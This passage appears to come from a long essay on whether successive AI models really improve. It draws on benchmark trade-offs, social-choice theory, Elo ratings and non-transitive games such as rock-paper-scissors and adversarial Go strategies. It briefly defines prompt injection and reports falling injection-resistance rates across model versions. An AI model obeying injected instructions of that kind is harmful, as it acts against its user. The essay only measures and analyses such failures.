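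In several settings, Opus 4.8 was also worse than its predecessor at resisting prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a web page or document to make a model do something its user did not ask for. Anthropic's additional safeguards closed the gap, so whether this counts as a regression depends on whether "successor" means the model alone or the product people use.

Sometimes one change in behaviour produces both the gain and the loss. OpenAI's 2025 system card for o3 reported a test of questions about public figures. The model answered 59% correctly, up from 47% for the earlier o1, but the share of answers with invented claims rose from 16% to 33%. OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims overall, including more true ones and more false ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a milder case, in which the model is more accurate than Opus 4.8 but invents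 facts slightly more often.

A small drop in a success rate can mean a large increase in failures. The blogger thezvi reports in *GPT 5.5* that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking resisted 99.8% of attacks in a prompt-injection test, while GPT-5.5 resisted 96.3%. The score fell by 3.5 points, but the failure rate rose more than eighteenfold, from 0.2% to 3.7%. GPT-5.5 also scored below the older GPT-5.2 Thinking, which resisted 97.1%. Thezvi doubts that the test is realistic, because 99.8% seems too high.

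Other losses are hard to measure. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but is bad at working out what the user wanted, a weakness he thought models no longer had. This is one commentator's judgement, though he adds that most feedback on the model has been negative.

### Better on most tests

The simplest way to handle mixed results is to call a system better if it wins on most tests, but developers do not always accept that ranking. Opus 5 beats Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 9 of the 14 measures for which Anthropic reports both scores, yet the company describes Opus 5 as "not more capable overall".

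The mismatch arises partly because the description comes from an assessment of catastrophic risk, where some abilities matter much more than others. Also, one of the 14 scores belongs to Claude Mythos 5, not Fable 5. And in Anthropic's own run of FrontierBench, a set of technical tasks, safety filters interrupted Fable 5 in 26% of the attempts and passed the requests to the older Opus 4.8, which explains part of Opus 5's lead on that benchmark.

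*Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes a model that ranked first on an index of nine tests, one point ahead of its nearest rival, but had the top score on only four of them.

Counting wins has a more serious fault, which is that it ignores their size. Take four invented systems with scores on three abilities:

| System | First ability | Second ability | Third ability | Better than the last on |
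|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 | |
| B | 11 | 11 | 4 | First and second |
| C | 12 | 5 | 5 | First and third |
| D | 6 | 6 | 6 | Second and third |

In a series of four systems, A to D, each new system is better than its predecessor on two of three abilities, but D is worse than A on all three. Each step raises two abilities by 1 point and lowers the other by 6. Over the three steps, each ability rises twice and falls once, so it ends 4 points lower.

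If the developer now built A again, it would beat D on everything. The developer could repeat this cycle forever, and every new model could truthfully be described as "better than the last on most tests".

Requiring a larger majority of abilities to improve does not fix the problem. Suppose each new system improves on nineteen of twenty abilities, as Opus 4.8 did over Opus 4.7. Suppose also that the nineteen each rise by 1 point, the other falls by 20, and a different ability falls each time. After twenty steps, every ability has risen nineteen times and fallen once, so it is 1 point lower than at the start.

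If each new generation gets worse at no more than k of m abilities, it takes at least m/k generations to produce a model that is worse than the original at all of them, because each ability must fall at least once. With twenty abilities and one loss per generation, the nineteenth successor is still as good as the original, or better, on at least one ability.

The losses also have to be large compared with the gains. In the example with twenty abilities, each loss is twenty times the size of a gain, and nothing suggests that AI development works like that. But in the table for Opus 4.7, the loss on one test is more than four times the largest gain. A successor can be better on most tests and still have losses like this, so "better on most tests" can't be used to order a chain of successors. We need a transitive relation, meaning that if B is better than A and C is better than B, then C is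 better than A.

### The small-improvement argument

A research team that uses AI both to fix software and to search long documents may try Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, learn exactly what each can do, and judge that neither is better for its work. This does not necessarily mean that the two are equally good.

Philosophers have a standard argument against this conclusion. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, so solving one more raises a model's score by 0.2 percentage points. Let Opus 4.7+ be an imaginary model identical to Opus 4.7 except that it solves one more problem.

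1. Opus 4.7+ is better than Opus 4.7, because it does everything the other does and solves one more problem.
2. If Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 were exactly equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other. So Opus 4.7+ would be better than Opus 4.6.
3. But one problem in 500 does not settle the matter. The team still judges that Opus 4.7+ is not better than Opus 4.6.
4. Therefore Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 are not equally good.

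Two things of equal weight behave differently. If a balance is level, a single grain tips it.

The argument depends on the team knowing that neither model is better. If the team just can't tell, one of them may be better, and a tiny improvement would leave the team just as unsure. This is a serious objection for AI systems, because test results are noisy and nobody has tested everything. A defender has to reply that the team would remain undecided even with perfect information. That seems plausible when the models do such different things well, but no test result could prove it.

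### Incomparable, on a par, or vague

Philosophers disagree about how two models compare when neither is better and they are not equally good. The answer affects what a developer can infer from a long series of models.

Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that some options are incomparable. He counted two options as incomparable if neither is better than the other and there is, or could be, a third option that is better than one of them but not better than the other. Opus 4.7+ is such an option, so on Raz's view there is no fact about how the two models compare overall, and looking for one is a mistake.

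If incomparable systems never count as worse, each release can be "not worse than" the one before it and the last can still be worse than the first. Suppose a developer releases Opus 4.7+, then Opus 4.6, then Opus 4.7. Opus 4.6 is not worse than Opus 4.7+, and Opus 4.7 is not worse than Opus 4.6, but Opus 4.7 is worse than Opus 4.7+ by one problem. The decline can also be larger, as when five successive systems score (12, 5), (4, 11), (10, 3), (2, 9) and (8, 1) on two abilities. Each successor gains on one ability and loses on the other, so none counts as worse than its predecessor, but the fifth system is far below the first on both.

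Ruth Chang thinks such options are comparable. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) she argues that two things can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides "better", "worse" and "equally good". Her example compares Mozart with Michelangelo. Mozart is clearly a better artist than Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad sculptor. A series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, could run from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo. She argues that a slight improvement in one respect cannot make two comparable artists incomparable, so Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. If neither is better and they are not equally good, they must be on a par.

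The same reasoning applies to AI. A version of Opus 4.7 that could hardly program would clearly be worse than Opus 4.6, and we could improve its programming one problem at a time. We would conclude that the two real models are on a par. Parity gives a developer more information than incomparability because it places the two models in the same region. A model that was much better in every respect could not be on a par with either. But parity is not transitive. A slightly improved Opus 4.7 is on a par with Opus 4.6, which is on a par with the original Opus 4.7, yet the improved version is better than the original.

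Chang's key step resembles the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it from being a heap, but removing enough grains leaves no heap. Each removal seems safe because "heap" is vague. John Broome suggested in *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?* (1997) that "better than" is vague in the same way. As we improve a model's programming ability, it goes from clearly worse than Opus 4.6 to clearly better. On this view, there is a range in between where it is neither true nor false that the model is better.

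Broome supports this with his "collapsing principle". If it is false that Opus 4.6 is better than Opus 4.7, but not false that Opus 4.7 is better than Opus 4.6, then Opus 4.7 has the advantage, so it is true that Opus 4.7 is better. It follows that "neither is better" cannot be definitely true of some pairs and vague of others in the same series. Some philosophers, including Erik Carlson, reject the principle.

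On a common account of vagueness, a vague word has many acceptable precise meanings, and a sentence is definitely true if it is true on all of them. Suppose every precise meaning of "better" ranks all systems in one line. Then a chain of systems, each "definitely not worse than" the one before, cannot end below its starting point. A chain in which each system is "not definitely worse than" the one before can end lower, because each comparison might hold on a different precise meaning. In the release order Opus 4.7+, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, at least one step is a decline on any given precise meaning, but there is no fact about which one.

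| View | How Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 compare | Can "not worse" at every step end in a worse system? |
|---|---|---|
| Incomparability (Raz) | They do not | Yes |
| Parity (Chang) | On a par, neither better nor equally good | Yes |
| Vagueness (Broome) | No definite answer | Not if each step is definitely not worse |

On all of these views, "better than" is transitive, although a few philosophers, such as Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels, deny this. If it is transitive, a developer who can show that each model is better than the last can conclude that the newest is better than the first. A developer who can show only that each model is not clearly worse than the last can't rule out that the newest is worse than the first, unless vagueness is the right account and the evidence rules out a decline on every acceptable meaning of "better".

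### Why weights do not settle the matter

One way to compare such systems is to give each ability a weight, add up the weighted scores and call the system with the higher total better. This method can rank any two systems and never produces circular rankings, but meaningful weights are hard to find.

Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, from *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), is about combining the preferences of voters, but it applies equally well if we replace the voters with abilities. Each ability ranks the systems from best to worst, and we want a rule that turns these rankings into one overall ranking. Suppose we ask the following of the rule:

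- It produces a complete ranking without loops, whatever the separate rankings are.
- If one system is ahead on every ability, it is ahead overall.
- The overall ranking of two systems depends only on how the abilities rank those two.

Arrow proved that with three or more systems, the only rules that meet all these conditions pick a single ability and always put the system that is ahead on it first, regardless of the other abilities.

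Majority counting fails the first condition, as the loop from A to D and back shows. Another popular rule, which gives points for each place in the ranking on each ability, fails the last condition. Suppose X beats Y on two abilities out of three, so X is ahead. Then two new systems appear that rank below both X and Y on the two abilities where X wins, and between Y and X on the third. With 3 points for first place, 2 for second, 1 for third and none for last, X gets 3 + 3 + 0 = 6 and Y gets 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, so Y is now ahead although neither X nor Y has changed.

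Arrow's rules use only the order of systems on each ability. Amartya Sen showed in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) that using interval scales doesn't help if each ability has its own separate scale. Suppose two systems score 53.4 and 64.3 on one ability. On an interval scale we may multiply the scores by a positive constant and add another constant, so we could just as well write 0 and 1, or 0 and 1,000. With only two systems in view, we can learn only which scored higher, so Arrow's result still applies.

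The abilities have no common unit. Opus 4.7 gained 10.9 points on SWE-bench Pro and lost 46.1 on long-context retrieval, so its total falls by 35.2 points if the two tests are weighted equally. If we score retrieval out of 10 instead of 100, the loss is 4.6 points and the total rises by 6.3. Although both tests report percentages, a point on one is not necessarily equivalent to a point on the other.

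If both scores are on ratio scales, which have a true zero, we can multiply them instead of adding them, and the comparison won't depend on the units. Opus 4.7 scores 1.20 times as high as Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.41 times as high on retrieval. The product of these ratios is about 0.5, so Opus 4.6 is ahead if both abilities count equally. We still have to choose how much each ability counts.

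The abilities often have different kinds of scale. We can measure in hours how long a task a system can complete, which gives a ratio scale, but for the quality of its writing we may have only readers' judgements of which text is better. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* (Hedden and Nebel, 2024) examines this problem for concepts such as democracy and welfare, which also combine several dimensions. It discusses an impossibility theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya, which says roughly that if groups of dimensions have separate scales, an overall ranking that never jumps when scores change slightly can take account of only one of the groups.

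A small example shows where the trouble comes from. Suppose that writing has only an ordinal scale, and that doubling a system's task length outweighs a fall in writing quality from 5 to 4. Any order-preserving rescaling is as good as another, so we could rewrite 5 and 4 as 1,000 and 1. Doubling must then outweigh every fall in writing, however bad. To keep writing relevant, we might say that it decides whenever the task lengths differ by less than a factor of two:

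| System | Task length | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1 hour | 5 |
| F | 1.9 hours | 4 |
| G | 3.6 hours | 3 |

E beats F on writing, F beats G on writing, and G beats E because its tasks are 3.6 times as long, so the rule produces a loop. We can avoid this by always ranking by task length first, or always by writing first, but then the other ability matters only as a tie-breaker.

Hedden and Nebel propose a qualitative framework that would make comparisons across dimensions meaningful. For AI, we might begin with judgements instead of numbers, for example that the step from one particular programmer to another matters more than the step from one particular writer to another. Enough consistent judgements of this kind would supply the missing common unit. But we can't extract these judgements from test scores, however many tests we run, because they are additional facts.

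### Better on every reasonable weighting

We may not need to choose a single set of weights. In his work on inequality, Sen recommended the more cautious approach of relying on the rankings that all reasonable measures share. By this standard, one AI system is better than another only if it ranks higher under every reasonable weighting of the abilities. If the weightings disagree, we leave the pair unranked.

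Like dominance, this relation is transitive, because if the total rises with each generation on a given weighting, the last generation's total is higher than the first's. How many pairs the relation ranks depends on which weightings count as reasonable. It is almost the same as dominance if every positive weighting is reasonable, and it ranks nearly every pair if only one is.

Suppose a weighting of three tests is reasonable if each test gets at least 10%, and that a percentage point is a fair unit on each. From Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, SWE-bench Pro rose by 4.9 points, Humanity's Last Exam without tools rose by 2.9 and GPQA Diamond fell by 0.6. From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, SWE-bench Pro rose by 10.9, BrowseComp fell by 4.4 and retrieval from a million tokens fell by 46.1. Since the weighted total changes linearly with the weights, we only have to check the extreme weightings, which give one test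 80% and the other two 10% each.

| Weights on the three tests | Change from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 | Change from Opus 4.6 to 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, 10%, 10% | +4.2 | +3.7 |
| 10%, 80%, 10% | +2.8 | −7.0 |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | +0.3 | −36.2 |

Opus 4.8 is better than Opus 4.7 on all these weightings, although it is slightly worse at GPQA. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 remain unranked. Opus 4.7 beats Opus 4.6 only when programming counts for more than about 70%, with the rest of the weight split equally between the other two tests.

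If Opus 4.7 can't be ranked against Opus 4.6, knowing that Opus 4.8 is better than Opus 4.7 does not tell us whether it is better than Opus 4.6, so somebody has to compare 4.8 with 4.6 directly. Among the four systems A to D, for which majority counting failed, even the first two can't be ranked without agreeing on weights. B is better than A if the first ability has 80% of the weight, but worse if all three abilities count equally.

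The ranking depends on the scale as well as the weights. Suppose we measure the percentage change in errors instead of the change in percentage points. Opus 4.8 makes about 14% fewer errors than Opus 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro and 5% fewer on Humanity's Last Exam, but 10% more on GPQA. With 80% of the weight on GPQA, switching to this measure puts Opus 4.7 ahead. If both ways of scoring are reasonable, this pair is unranked too. If we allowed every order-preserving rescaling, we could rank two systems only when one dominated the other, since we could always stretch the scale on which the new system lost until that loss outweighed its gains.

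The repair therefore depends on which weightings count as reasonable, and in practice people defend quite different ones. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise tests that choose fields of work by their share of the economy. Their own test covers eleven fields in which they expect the most advanced models to matter most, including chip design, biology and law. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering, so a software company could fairly reject that ranking for its own purposes.

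Chilson and Schwitzgebel's doubts about listing and weighting abilities apply less when someone compares two systems for a stated purpose, because the purpose rules out many weightings. But "better" must then refer to the same purpose at every step in a chain of successors.

### When gains are very large

Someone who expects an intelligence explosion might think this problem arises only when the differences between systems are small. If a system is a thousand times better at most things and slightly worse at one, the weight given to each ability hardly matters.

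A chain of systems that never dominates humans can still become better than them on every reasonable weighting, meaning every weighting that gives each ability at least 10%. In the earlier chain, humans score 5 on each of three abilities, and the n-th system scores 5 + n on the first two and 3 − 1/n on the third. The weighting least favourable to the system gives 80% to the third ability and 10% to each of the others. The system's weighted advantage is then 0.2n, and its weighted disadvantage is 0.8 × (2 + 1/n). At generation 8, the advantage is 1.6 and the disadvantage is 1.7, so humans are still ahead. At generation 9, the advantage is 1.8 and the disadvantage is about 1.69, and every system from then on is better than humans on every reasonable weighting.

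The result relies on gains that grow without limit, measured on a scale where the size of a gain is meaningful. Suppose we rescale the first two abilities so that the n-th system scores 5 + n/(n + 1) on each instead of 5 + n. The order is the same, but the two gains together never reach 2, while the loss on the third ability is always more than 2, so with equal weights humans always stay ahead. Tests with a maximum score also limit gains. If Opus 4.7 had solved every problem on SWE-bench Pro, it would have gained 46.6 points over Opus 4.6, barely more than the 46.1 it lost on long retrieval.

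The claim also assumes that enough of one ability can always make up for a shortage of another, which is how a weighted sum of scores works. Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention an alternative in which serious incompetence at an important kind of task keeps the overall score low, however well the system does elsewhere. Many jobs are like this. Suppose a job requires a system to find the right passage in a very long document and then fix a program accordingly. If we treat the two test scores as independent chances of success, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 42% of the time (0.534 × 0.783) and Opus 4.7 about 21%. Even if Opus 4.7 never failed at programming, it would succeed only 32% of the time.

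## How games turn wins over predecessors into a scale

Competitive games avoid the problem of weighing one ability against another. A chess program may be good at openings and poor at endgames, but the rules reduce everything it does to a win, a draw or a loss. The weaker player sometimes wins, and rating systems use the frequency of those upsets to calculate the gap in strength between players. When each system in a series beats its predecessor, the size of each improvement can therefore be measured.

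### The Elo formula

The physicist Arpad Elo devised the best-known rating system. In *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, Elo (1978) describes how it converts differences in rating into expected scores, and scores back into differences. A win counts as 1 point and a draw as half a point, so a player can score 64% by winning 64 games out of 100 and losing 36, or by winning 40, drawing 48 and losing 12.

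The Irish Chess Union's *Basic Rating Formulae* uses the common modern version of the Elo formula. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, that player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)). Dividing this by the opponent's expected score gives the odds, 10^(D/400). A lead of 100 points gives odds of 1.78 to 1, or an expected score of 64%. Each further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.78.

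Suppose that each system in a successor chain scores 64% against the one before it, which is odds of about 1.78 to 1. After ten steps, the formula puts the newest system 1,000 points above the first. The odds multiply at each step, reaching about 316 to 1, so the newest system should score 99.7% against the first, even if the two have never played each other.

After each game, a player's new rating is the old one plus K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a constant. If K is 10, a player facing someone rated 100 points lower gains 3.6 points for a win and loses 6.4 for a defeat. Over many such games, the gains and losses cancel out if the player scores 64%.

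### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that each player has one underlying strength. Elo supposed that a player's performances vary around an average, with small deviations more common than large ones, and that the player who performs better in a game wins it.

Elo's method also assumes that leads add up along a chain. If A scores 64% against B, and B scores 64% against C, then A must score 76% against C. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, show that a game can have a clear order and still break this rule. Suppose that the newest of three systems scores 55% against each of the others, while the middle one scores 95% against the oldest. If all three play each other equally often, the newest system's scores from its two match-ups add up to 1.10 and the middle system's to 1.40. Elo's method then rates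 the middle system higher, even though the newest beats both of the others.

The last assumption is the curve that links leads to scores. Elo used the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, whereas the formula above uses the logistic curve. They agree closely for small leads:

| Rating lead | Expected score, logistic curve | Expected score, normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64% | 64% |
| 200 | 76% | 76% |
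| 400 | 91% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 99.98% |

With a rating gap of 1,000, the first system should score about one point in 317 on one curve and one in 4,900 on the other. Matches are rarely long enough to tell which curve is right.

ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* examined games between human players and found that favourites often scored less than their ratings predicted. In 836 games with a gap of exactly 400 points, the higher-rated players scored 88.2%, the score the logistic formula predicts for a gap of about 350. Errors like this can build up over a long chain of comparisons.

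If each system in a chain wins every game against its predecessor, we learn their order but nothing about the distances between them. Elo points out that a score of 100% gives an indeterminate rating, because every large enough lead predicts it equally well. The International Chess Federation, FIDE (2023), lists a notional 800 points in its table for such a score.

This also makes large leads hard to check directly. With a true lead of 1,000 points and no draws, the stronger player has about a 73% chance of winning every game in a 100-game match. Measuring such a lead usually requires playing opponents of intermediate strength and assuming that leads add up.

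### Why nobody has "twice the Elo"

Elo chose an interval scale, citing Stevens's classification. He took the reference point of 2,000 for a strong club player from chess tradition and set the numbers high enough that no rating would be negative. He writes that other numbers would have worked just as well, because only the differences between ratings matter.

Ratios of Elo ratings, like ratios of Celsius temperatures, have no meaning. A program rated 3,600 has 1.29 times the rating of a human rated 2,800, but subtracting 2,000 from every rating would make the ratio exactly 2 without changing the prediction for any game.

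We can get a ratio scale by converting each rating R into 10^(R/400), which statisticians call Bradley–Terry strength. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that this quantity has a true zero, at which a player loses to everyone. Doubling it doubles a player's odds against any opponent. But a player who is "twice as strong" as another leads by only 120 points and has an expected score of 67% against them. The program that is 800 points ahead is a hundred times as strong as the human in this sense, but not necessarily a hundred times as good at chess.

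### Linking engines to humans

Chess programs, or engines, mostly play each other. Ratings from those games alone can't be compared with human ratings, since adding 500 points to every engine wouldn't change any prediction about their games. To link the two groups, some engines have to play humans whose ratings are known. An engine that scores 64% against humans averaging 2,400 gets a rating of about 2,500, and every other engine's rating then shifts by the same amount as that engine's.

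An engine's rating on the human scale holds only for particular conditions. Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang vs Leela Chess Zero* put an early version of Leela, an engine that learns by playing itself, at about 2,500 on that scale, but added that this depended on the time limit, the hardware and the position. On the website, the engine searched about 2,000 positions a move, compared with at least 25,000 on a good graphics card.

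Chess engine ratings are now only loosely tied to the human scale. *Leela Chess Zero traps Stockfish in the King's Indian Defense, Simagin variation*, a post on Lichess, gives ratings of 3,639 for Stockfish and 3,623 for Leela in one engine tournament. If those ratings were on the human scale, a player rated 2,800 would score less than 1% against either engine. A match would therefore be a poor measure of the gap, and any estimate has to come from older games against humans and a long series of games between engines.

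The top engines also draw so often from the normal starting position that tournaments make them start from unbalanced ones. The forum essay asks whether this tests another aspect of chess skill or is no longer quite chess. Either way, the gap between two engines depends on the openings the organisers choose.

### Giving the human a head start

Handicap games are another way to measure the gap. If the engine starts without one of its pieces, humans win often enough to give a usable score.

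Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes an event in which Leela started 31 games without a rook. The humans had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela played at blitz speed. Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5, a score of 71%. That score corresponds to a rating 155 points above its opponents' average of 2,166, so Leela performed at 2,321 without a rook. The organisers estimate that a human would need a rating of about 2,400 for an even match at rook odds, and about 2,600 at knight odds. The event included only two games at knight odds, so the knight-odds estimate rests mainly on other experience.

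Fast games favour the engine much more. In blitz, Leela had a performance rating of 2,909 at rook odds against grandmasters from the world's top 50. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Hikaru Nakamura lost a blitz match at knight odds by 14 to 2 and another at rook odds by 9.5 to 4.5. In 2026 the Leela Chess Zero project offered a prize to the first strong player to achieve a winning score when Leela gave up its queen for a knight. According to the project's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at three minutes plus one second a move, and only Jeffery Xiong achieved a winning score, by 20 to 14.

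These results are good evidence that engines are far ahead of humans, and they don't depend on Elo's curve. Leela has reached a landmark by beating masters despite starting without a rook. Its versions also form a real successor chain, because each learns from games that earlier versions played, and in chess that chain has led far beyond humans.

The results are less useful for measuring the distance in Elo points, because that requires knowing how many points a rook is worth, which varies with the clock and the players' level. Leela also had no single strength at rook odds, since its performance rating was 2,321 against the whole field but 2,417 against the titled players. The organisers attribute this to Leela accepting early draws by repetition when the opening goes badly, which weaker players take while stronger ones play on.

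Handicap chess also rewards different skills. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that finding the best moves matters much less than creating and maintaining tension. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) describes a network trained for such games. The network beat grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman at knight odds with 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses. Some of the progress in odds games is therefore progress at playing from bad positions.

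### Felten's argument from chess

In 2018 the computer scientist Ed Felten used chess to question Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Writing for Princeton CITP, he showed that the ratings of the best chess programs had risen in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, even though computing power and the performance of algorithms had grown exponentially over the same period.

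Felten then asks what would happen if designing machines were like chess. If each increase in intelligence depended on the logarithm of the designer's intelligence, intelligence at time T would grow like T × log T, barely faster than a straight line, and there would be no explosion. He finds such diminishing returns very plausible, though he says nobody can know for sure.

The argument depends on Elo being the right measure. Readers objected that a straight line in Elo is exponential growth in quality. Felten agreed in a follow-up, Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), that one could exponentiate the ratings to get a system, which he calls "ExpElo", that makes exactly the same predictions as Elo. Ratings rose by about 50 Elo points a year. On ExpElo, with the usual 400-point formula, that is about 33% growth a year, or more than 5,000-fold over 30 years.

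He defends Elo ratings as the natural measure because chess officials adopted them long before the debate about AI, and because they divide human players into evenly spaced classes 200 points wide. Arpad Elo says the 200-point classes were a tradition before him, and he kept them because players accepted them. The even spacing reflects what chess players found convenient, so it gives no reason to think that moving from 2,000 to 2,200 is as large a gain in intelligence as moving from 3,000 to 3,200.

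One reader argued that we have only an order, so any numerical measure is arbitrary. Felten conceded that this is "arguably correct for chess". He conceded too much, because we also know how often players beat each other, and those frequencies are the same whether we use Elo or ExpElo. We can therefore state his finding without choosing between the two scales. Each year of exponential progress in hardware and software multiplied a program's odds of beating the previous year's best by about the same factor. We can't call this linear or exponential growth in intelligence without specifying how the odds of winning relate to intelligence.

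Felten's other observation, that no player can be better than perfect, also holds after the change of scale. If an engine plays half its games without a mistake, it will at least draw those games against a perfect opponent. It therefore scores 25% or more overall, which puts it within about 200 points of a perfect player's rating. Felten cites research that places perfect play near 3,600, and he predicted in 2018 that ratings would soon stop rising. The tournament rating of 3,639 does not refute the estimate, because the two figures may come from scales with different zeros. However, a ceiling on chess is not evidence of a ceiling on the ability to design machines.

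### When beating the last version leads nowhere

In rock-paper-scissors, paper beats rock, scissors beat paper, and rock beats scissors. The same kind of cycle can occur in complicated games. Its cause differs from that of the majority cycles among test scores, because in a game each system beats its predecessor head to head.

*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) studies games in which programs train by playing themselves. It proves that, under mild conditions, every such game is the sum of two parts. In the first, each player has a rating, and the difference in ratings decides the result. In the second, every player's wins against some opponents are balanced by losses to others. Self-play relies on the first part, because it assumes that a version that beats the last one will also beat all the earlier ones.

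Their "disc game" has only the second part. A simplified version places twelve players at the hours on a clock face, and each player beats anyone less than half a turn behind it. If the first system is at 12 o'clock, its successor at 1 o'clock beats it, the system at 2 o'clock beats that one, and so on. The twelfth successor is back at 12 o'clock and is identical to the first system.

If every system scores 64% against its predecessor, adding up the leads around the clock gives 1,200 points. The formula then predicts that the last system will score 99.9% against the first, but it actually scores 50%. If all twelve systems play each other equally often, Elo's method gives them all the same rating. The 1,200-point gap arises entirely because each system is compared only with the one before it.

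More matches would expose this cycle, but we can't always know that we have played enough. Someone who has seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper is simply better. Balduzzi and colleagues note that an agent that seems inferior could always turn out to be part of a cycle nobody has fully observed.

How much cycles matter varies from game to game. Bertrand and colleagues describe chess and Go as mostly free of them, while the strategy game StarCraft II has many. Developers of a StarCraft program trained it against all previous players in its league to keep its training from cycling.

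### Current, past and possible opponents

The computer scientist Thomas Miconi sorted out what "progress" means in such cases. He studied coevolution, in which programs evolve by competing with one another. Miconi (2009), in *Why Coevolution Doesn't "Work"*, distinguishes three meanings:

- **Local progress** is better performance against current opponents.
- **Historical progress** is better performance against all opponents met so far.
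- **Global progress** is better performance against all possible opponents.

On the clock face, the system at 5 o'clock beats all five systems before it, and each of those beats all of its own predecessors. A developer who tested every new version against the whole archive would see steady historical progress for five generations. But there would be no global progress, since each of the twelve systems beats five others, loses to five and draws with one.

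Miconi compares mistaking historical progress for global progress to using a training set as a test set. Past opponents have shaped the new system, so its results against them are weak evidence of how it would perform against new types of opponents.

Miconi's doctoral thesis, *The Road to Everywhere* (2007), describes an experiment in which Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano evolved predators and prey. In one version, new individuals had to compete against earlier champions as well as current ones. They became more reliable at beating their own ancestors, but in some circumstances they lost to individuals that had evolved without this requirement.

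The thesis also reports Sevan Ficici's proof that historical progress can guarantee global progress, depending on what counts as a solution. The guarantee holds if the solution is a Nash equilibrium, a strategy (often a random mixture of simpler ones) such that no other strategy does better against it than it does against itself. It fails if the solution is the strategy with the highest average score, which is closer to what most people mean by "better". Even where the guarantee holds, it requires keeping every past opponent and continuing to test against all of them.

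Simione and Nolfi (2019) likewise warn that prolonged progress against competitors need not be global progress. They quote biologists who list other possible outcomes of an evolutionary arms race: one side may die out, one or both may settle at an optimum, or the race may cycle forever.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to amateurs' tricks

Cycles can arise in Go as well as in games like StarCraft. Training by self-play had already produced Go programs far stronger than any professional. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes how researchers trained other programs purely to defeat a particular one of these and found a strategy that exploited a blind spot.

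One of the researchers, an expert Go player, then used the strategy by hand to beat programs that top professionals normally can't beat, winning 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on one Go server at the time. The strategy is poor Go, and a novice can easily learn to resist it. So strong programs beat professionals, professionals can beat the strategy, and the strategy beats strong programs.

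In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to defend Go programs: training on examples of the known attack, repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different type of neural network. Some of the defended programs almost never lost to attacks they had seen, but none withstood newly trained attackers, most of which exploited variations of the same weakness. One attacker won more than half its games against the strongest version of the program KataGo from May 2024.

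In Miconi's terms, the defended programs made historical progress that did not extend to all opponents. They will still beat a professional who does not know the trick. But a rating of "far above human" is based on results against the opponents a program has met, so it does not rule out an opponent, human or machine, that wins by a method nobody has tried.

### What games have and open-ended work lacks

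Games have fixed rules that decide who won, and programs can easily play millions of them. In self-play, the opponent improves along with the player, so the test never becomes too easy. According to the forum essay, being good at a game is almost the same as being likely to win it. The two aren't identical, because engines beat humans partly by never making a clear mistake, and we might hesitate to call an engine infinitely better at chess just because it never loses.

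Most work is not a contest. If one AI system beats another in 99.9% of programming competitions, its odds of winning are about 1,000 to 1, but the essay argues that this does not make it a thousand times better at programming. The slower system may write programs that are nearly as good, and a win counts the same whether the winner finished a second or a year earlier. In research, there may be no agreed way to tell who won.

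Open-ended work can be judged without a rival, for example by testing whether a bridge carries its load or a drug cures patients. Chess ratings lack this independent standard. If every player became worse by the same amount overnight, nobody's rating would change. Elo considered it essential for a rating to keep roughly the same meaning from one era to the next, but game results alone can't ensure this.

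One could turn design into a game by giving several AI systems the same computing power and time, having each build a chess engine, and letting the engines play each other. The results would rate the systems as designers of chess engines on an interval scale. But Chalmers's proportionality thesis requires designers and their designs to be on the same scale, and the tournament directly rates only the designs.

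## When the tests change from one generation to the next

New chess programs can still play old ones because the rules of chess have not changed, but tests of more general abilities change every few months. Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models, combines about ten tests into one score, the Intelligence Index. On version 4.2, which Artificial Analysis (2026) published on 4 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was 4 points ahead of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Within five days the company had upgraded one test and replaced another, and on the new version, 4.3, Astra led by 6 points, with 53 to Sol's 47. Later, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gave Astra 57.

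Astra's score can move like this without any change in Astra. The upgraded test, Terminal-Bench, gives models tasks to carry out through a computer's command line. It makes up 10% of the index, and Astra is 19.2 percentage points ahead of Sol on the new version, so it accounts for about 1.9 of the 6 points.

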